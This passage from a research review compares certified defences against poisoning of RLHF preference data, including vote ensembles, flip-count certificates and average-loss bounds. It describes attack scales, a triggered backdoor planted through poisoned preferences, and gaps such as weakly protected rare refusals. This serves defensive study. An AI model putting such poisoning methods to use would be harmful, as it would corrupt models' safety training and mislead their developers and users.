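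Known attacks alter many more records than these certificates cover. Wu and colleagues' attack on a reward model needed around 90 flips, and Rando and Tramèr's smallest effective attack used 212 records. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size they tested, though mainly during pretraining. Certifying a simple vote against 250 altered records would take at least 501 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 320 of HH-RLHF's comparisons.

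Ghitu and Wicker did reach that scale on an easier task, choosing the right software tool for a request. They used supervised fine-tuning to train 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 examples each. The median certificate was 249 altered examples. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one GPU, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163.

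It is unknown how much certification would reduce the quality of preference-trained models. The paper reports accuracy only for the tool task, doesn't compare it with that of a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, and gives no measure of how helpful or harmless the DPO ensembles were. It also concludes that supervised fine-tuning is more secure than DPO, but the difference in certificates may come from the task, since choosing among 150 tools leaves much less room for disagreement than writing free text.

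The ensembles also resisted an actual attack far larger than their certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker used the method from PoisonBench to plant mentions of a target in 10% of the preference data. In the worst case for a single model, mentions of Tesla rose by 49 points when the trigger was present, compared with 6 points for the corresponding ensemble. Voting may not explain the whole difference, because each model in the ensemble trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and so had less opportunity to learn the backdoor.

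### Guarantees about the average

An attacker who rates responses while a model is learning can adapt each false rating to what the model has learned so far. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certify against this kind of attacker. In their setting, each new record comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, and the attacker can see the model before choosing it. They bound the model's long-run average loss:

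$$\text{average loss} \le \sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] - \lambda(\theta)\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model, $z$ is the attacker's record, $\theta'$ is the model after the next update, and $\ell$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The function $\lambda$ can be any function that makes the bound small. Over a long run, the increases and decreases in $\lambda$ cancel out, which leaves a bound on the loss alone.

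They applied this to HelpSteer, the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, which uses scores from 0 to 4 instead of comparisons. The reward model was linear, with 30 features taken from BERT, an older language model. The paper gives separate bounds for helpfulness and correctness, but only as curves. Both depended heavily on the learning rate and regularization strength. Models trained with poor settings had weak certificates and were also vulnerable to the attacks tested. In similar tests on images, with 1% to 5% of records corrupted, no attack exceeded its bound. These bounds cover average loss, so an attacker could completely reverse one rare preference without exceeding them.

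*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee against an attacker who can rewrite a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, including the responses. The method fits a reward model, sets aside the fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that fit worst, refits the model on the rest, and repeats. It then looks for behaviour that scores well under every reward model still consistent with the data. With high probability, the expected reward of that behaviour falls short of the best achievable by an amount that grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$, or to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when the data cover fewer kinds of behaviour.

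This guarantee requires preference probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1. Several bounds contain a factor $\kappa$, the steepest slope of the log-odds over the allowed range. That slope is 4 at an even split, 101 at 99% agreement and 1,001 at 99.9%, so strong preferences make the guarantee much weaker. In practice, however, the trimming step may work best on those preferences, because false labels stand out most there. The proofs assume that rewards are linear in known features, and the only experiments are preliminary simulations in a grid world.

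Two other kinds of bound can look like certificates but are not. Kusaka and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each derive the minimum number of flips for an attacker who wants one particular model, but another harmful model might take fewer. The bounds for Yang and colleagues' Trim-K defence limit how far the weights of a log-linear model can move, but they do not guarantee its answer to any prompt.

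### How certificates treat strong preferences

How much protection a preference gets from many supporting records depends on the certification method. Suppose that training simply takes the majority of the labels it sees, with ties going against the refusal. On one pair, 99 of 100 labels favour the refusal, and on another, 60 do. The table gives the number of flips each certificate covers. When there are ten models, the labels are divided among them as evenly as possible.

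| Certificate | 99 of 100 labels | 60 of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One model, exact calculation | 48 | 9 |
| Ten models, simple vote | 4 | 4 |
| Ten models, counting the flips each can withstand | 23 | 4 |
| Smoothing with 30% random flips | 13 | 0 |

The simple vote gives both pairs the same protection. All ten models choose the refusal in each case, and the method assumes that one flip could change any model's choice. That is true of a model trained on six labels for the refusal and four against, but a model with ten for and none against can withstand four flips. Strong agreement among the labels therefore increases the certified protection only if the certificate accounts for how each model's prediction depends on its labels, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues' does. For one type of very wide network, they show that the prediction is a sum of the training labels, each weighted by the similarity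 of its example to the question. An attacker does best by flipping the most heavily weighted labels first, so a preference backed by many similar examples takes more flips to reverse.

In real training, honest labels that agree with one another pull a displaced margin back towards its proper value. Sosnin and colleagues' method does not fully account for this correction because it treats a weight's current range and its next update as independent. The ranges it calculates can therefore widen from step to step but never narrow.

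Partition and vote handles a firm rule badly when the rule rests on only a few records. If five comparisons teach a model to refuse some rare kind of request, at most five of 100 models will be trained on any of them. The rest will answer based on whatever else they learned. If most of them comply, the ensemble will give the wrong answer with a strong certificate, because the proof protects the ensemble's answer whether or not it is the one people wanted.

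None of these works measures how certificates vary with agreement rates or margins. The closest evidence comes from a test in which Ghitu and Wicker's ensembles voted on phrases of five tokens. Certificates became stronger after the first two phrases because the models tended to converge on the same stock refusal. This fits the idea that refusals are well protected. But Ghitu and Wicker also attribute part of the effect to the small amount of data each model had, and models may share a stock phrase even where annotators disagreed.

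### Softening

A certificate that the preferred answer wins doesn't limit how much an attack can weaken the preference. For the pair where 99 of 100 labels favor the refusal, flipping nine labels removes more than half of the reward margin. The refusal still wins, as the exact certificate guarantees for up to 48 flips, but other qualities could now outweigh the refusal in RLHF.

Sosnin and colleagues' method can bound changes in numerical predictions as well as decisions. They used it to bound how far poisoned labels could move a predicted steering angle, and the same calculation could in principle bound the fall in a reward model's margin. Bose and colleagues' bound also captures some softening, because their loss rises whenever a correct score falls below 1. It does not capture falls that stop above 1, and it averages over all responses.

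A simpler option would be to average the probabilities of many separately trained reward models instead of counting their votes. If the training data is divided among 100 models without regard to labels, one flipped label affects one model and can move the average by at most 0.01. This would also limit the swings that Xu and Kankanhalli warned about. In the three-option example, one flip lowered the inferred preference for the refusal over the half instructions from 67% to 50%, whereas an averaged prediction of 67% could fall only to 66%.

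The guarantee would be much weaker for margins. An average of 0.99 could still fall to 0.98, which lowers the margin by 0.70, as much as flipping one of 100 labels on a single pair. The guarantee would also cover only the reward models. The language model trains on their scores for a huge number of responses, and small shifts in many of those scores could add up. None of these works tests averaging on preference data or extends a bound on the margin to the language model's behaviour.
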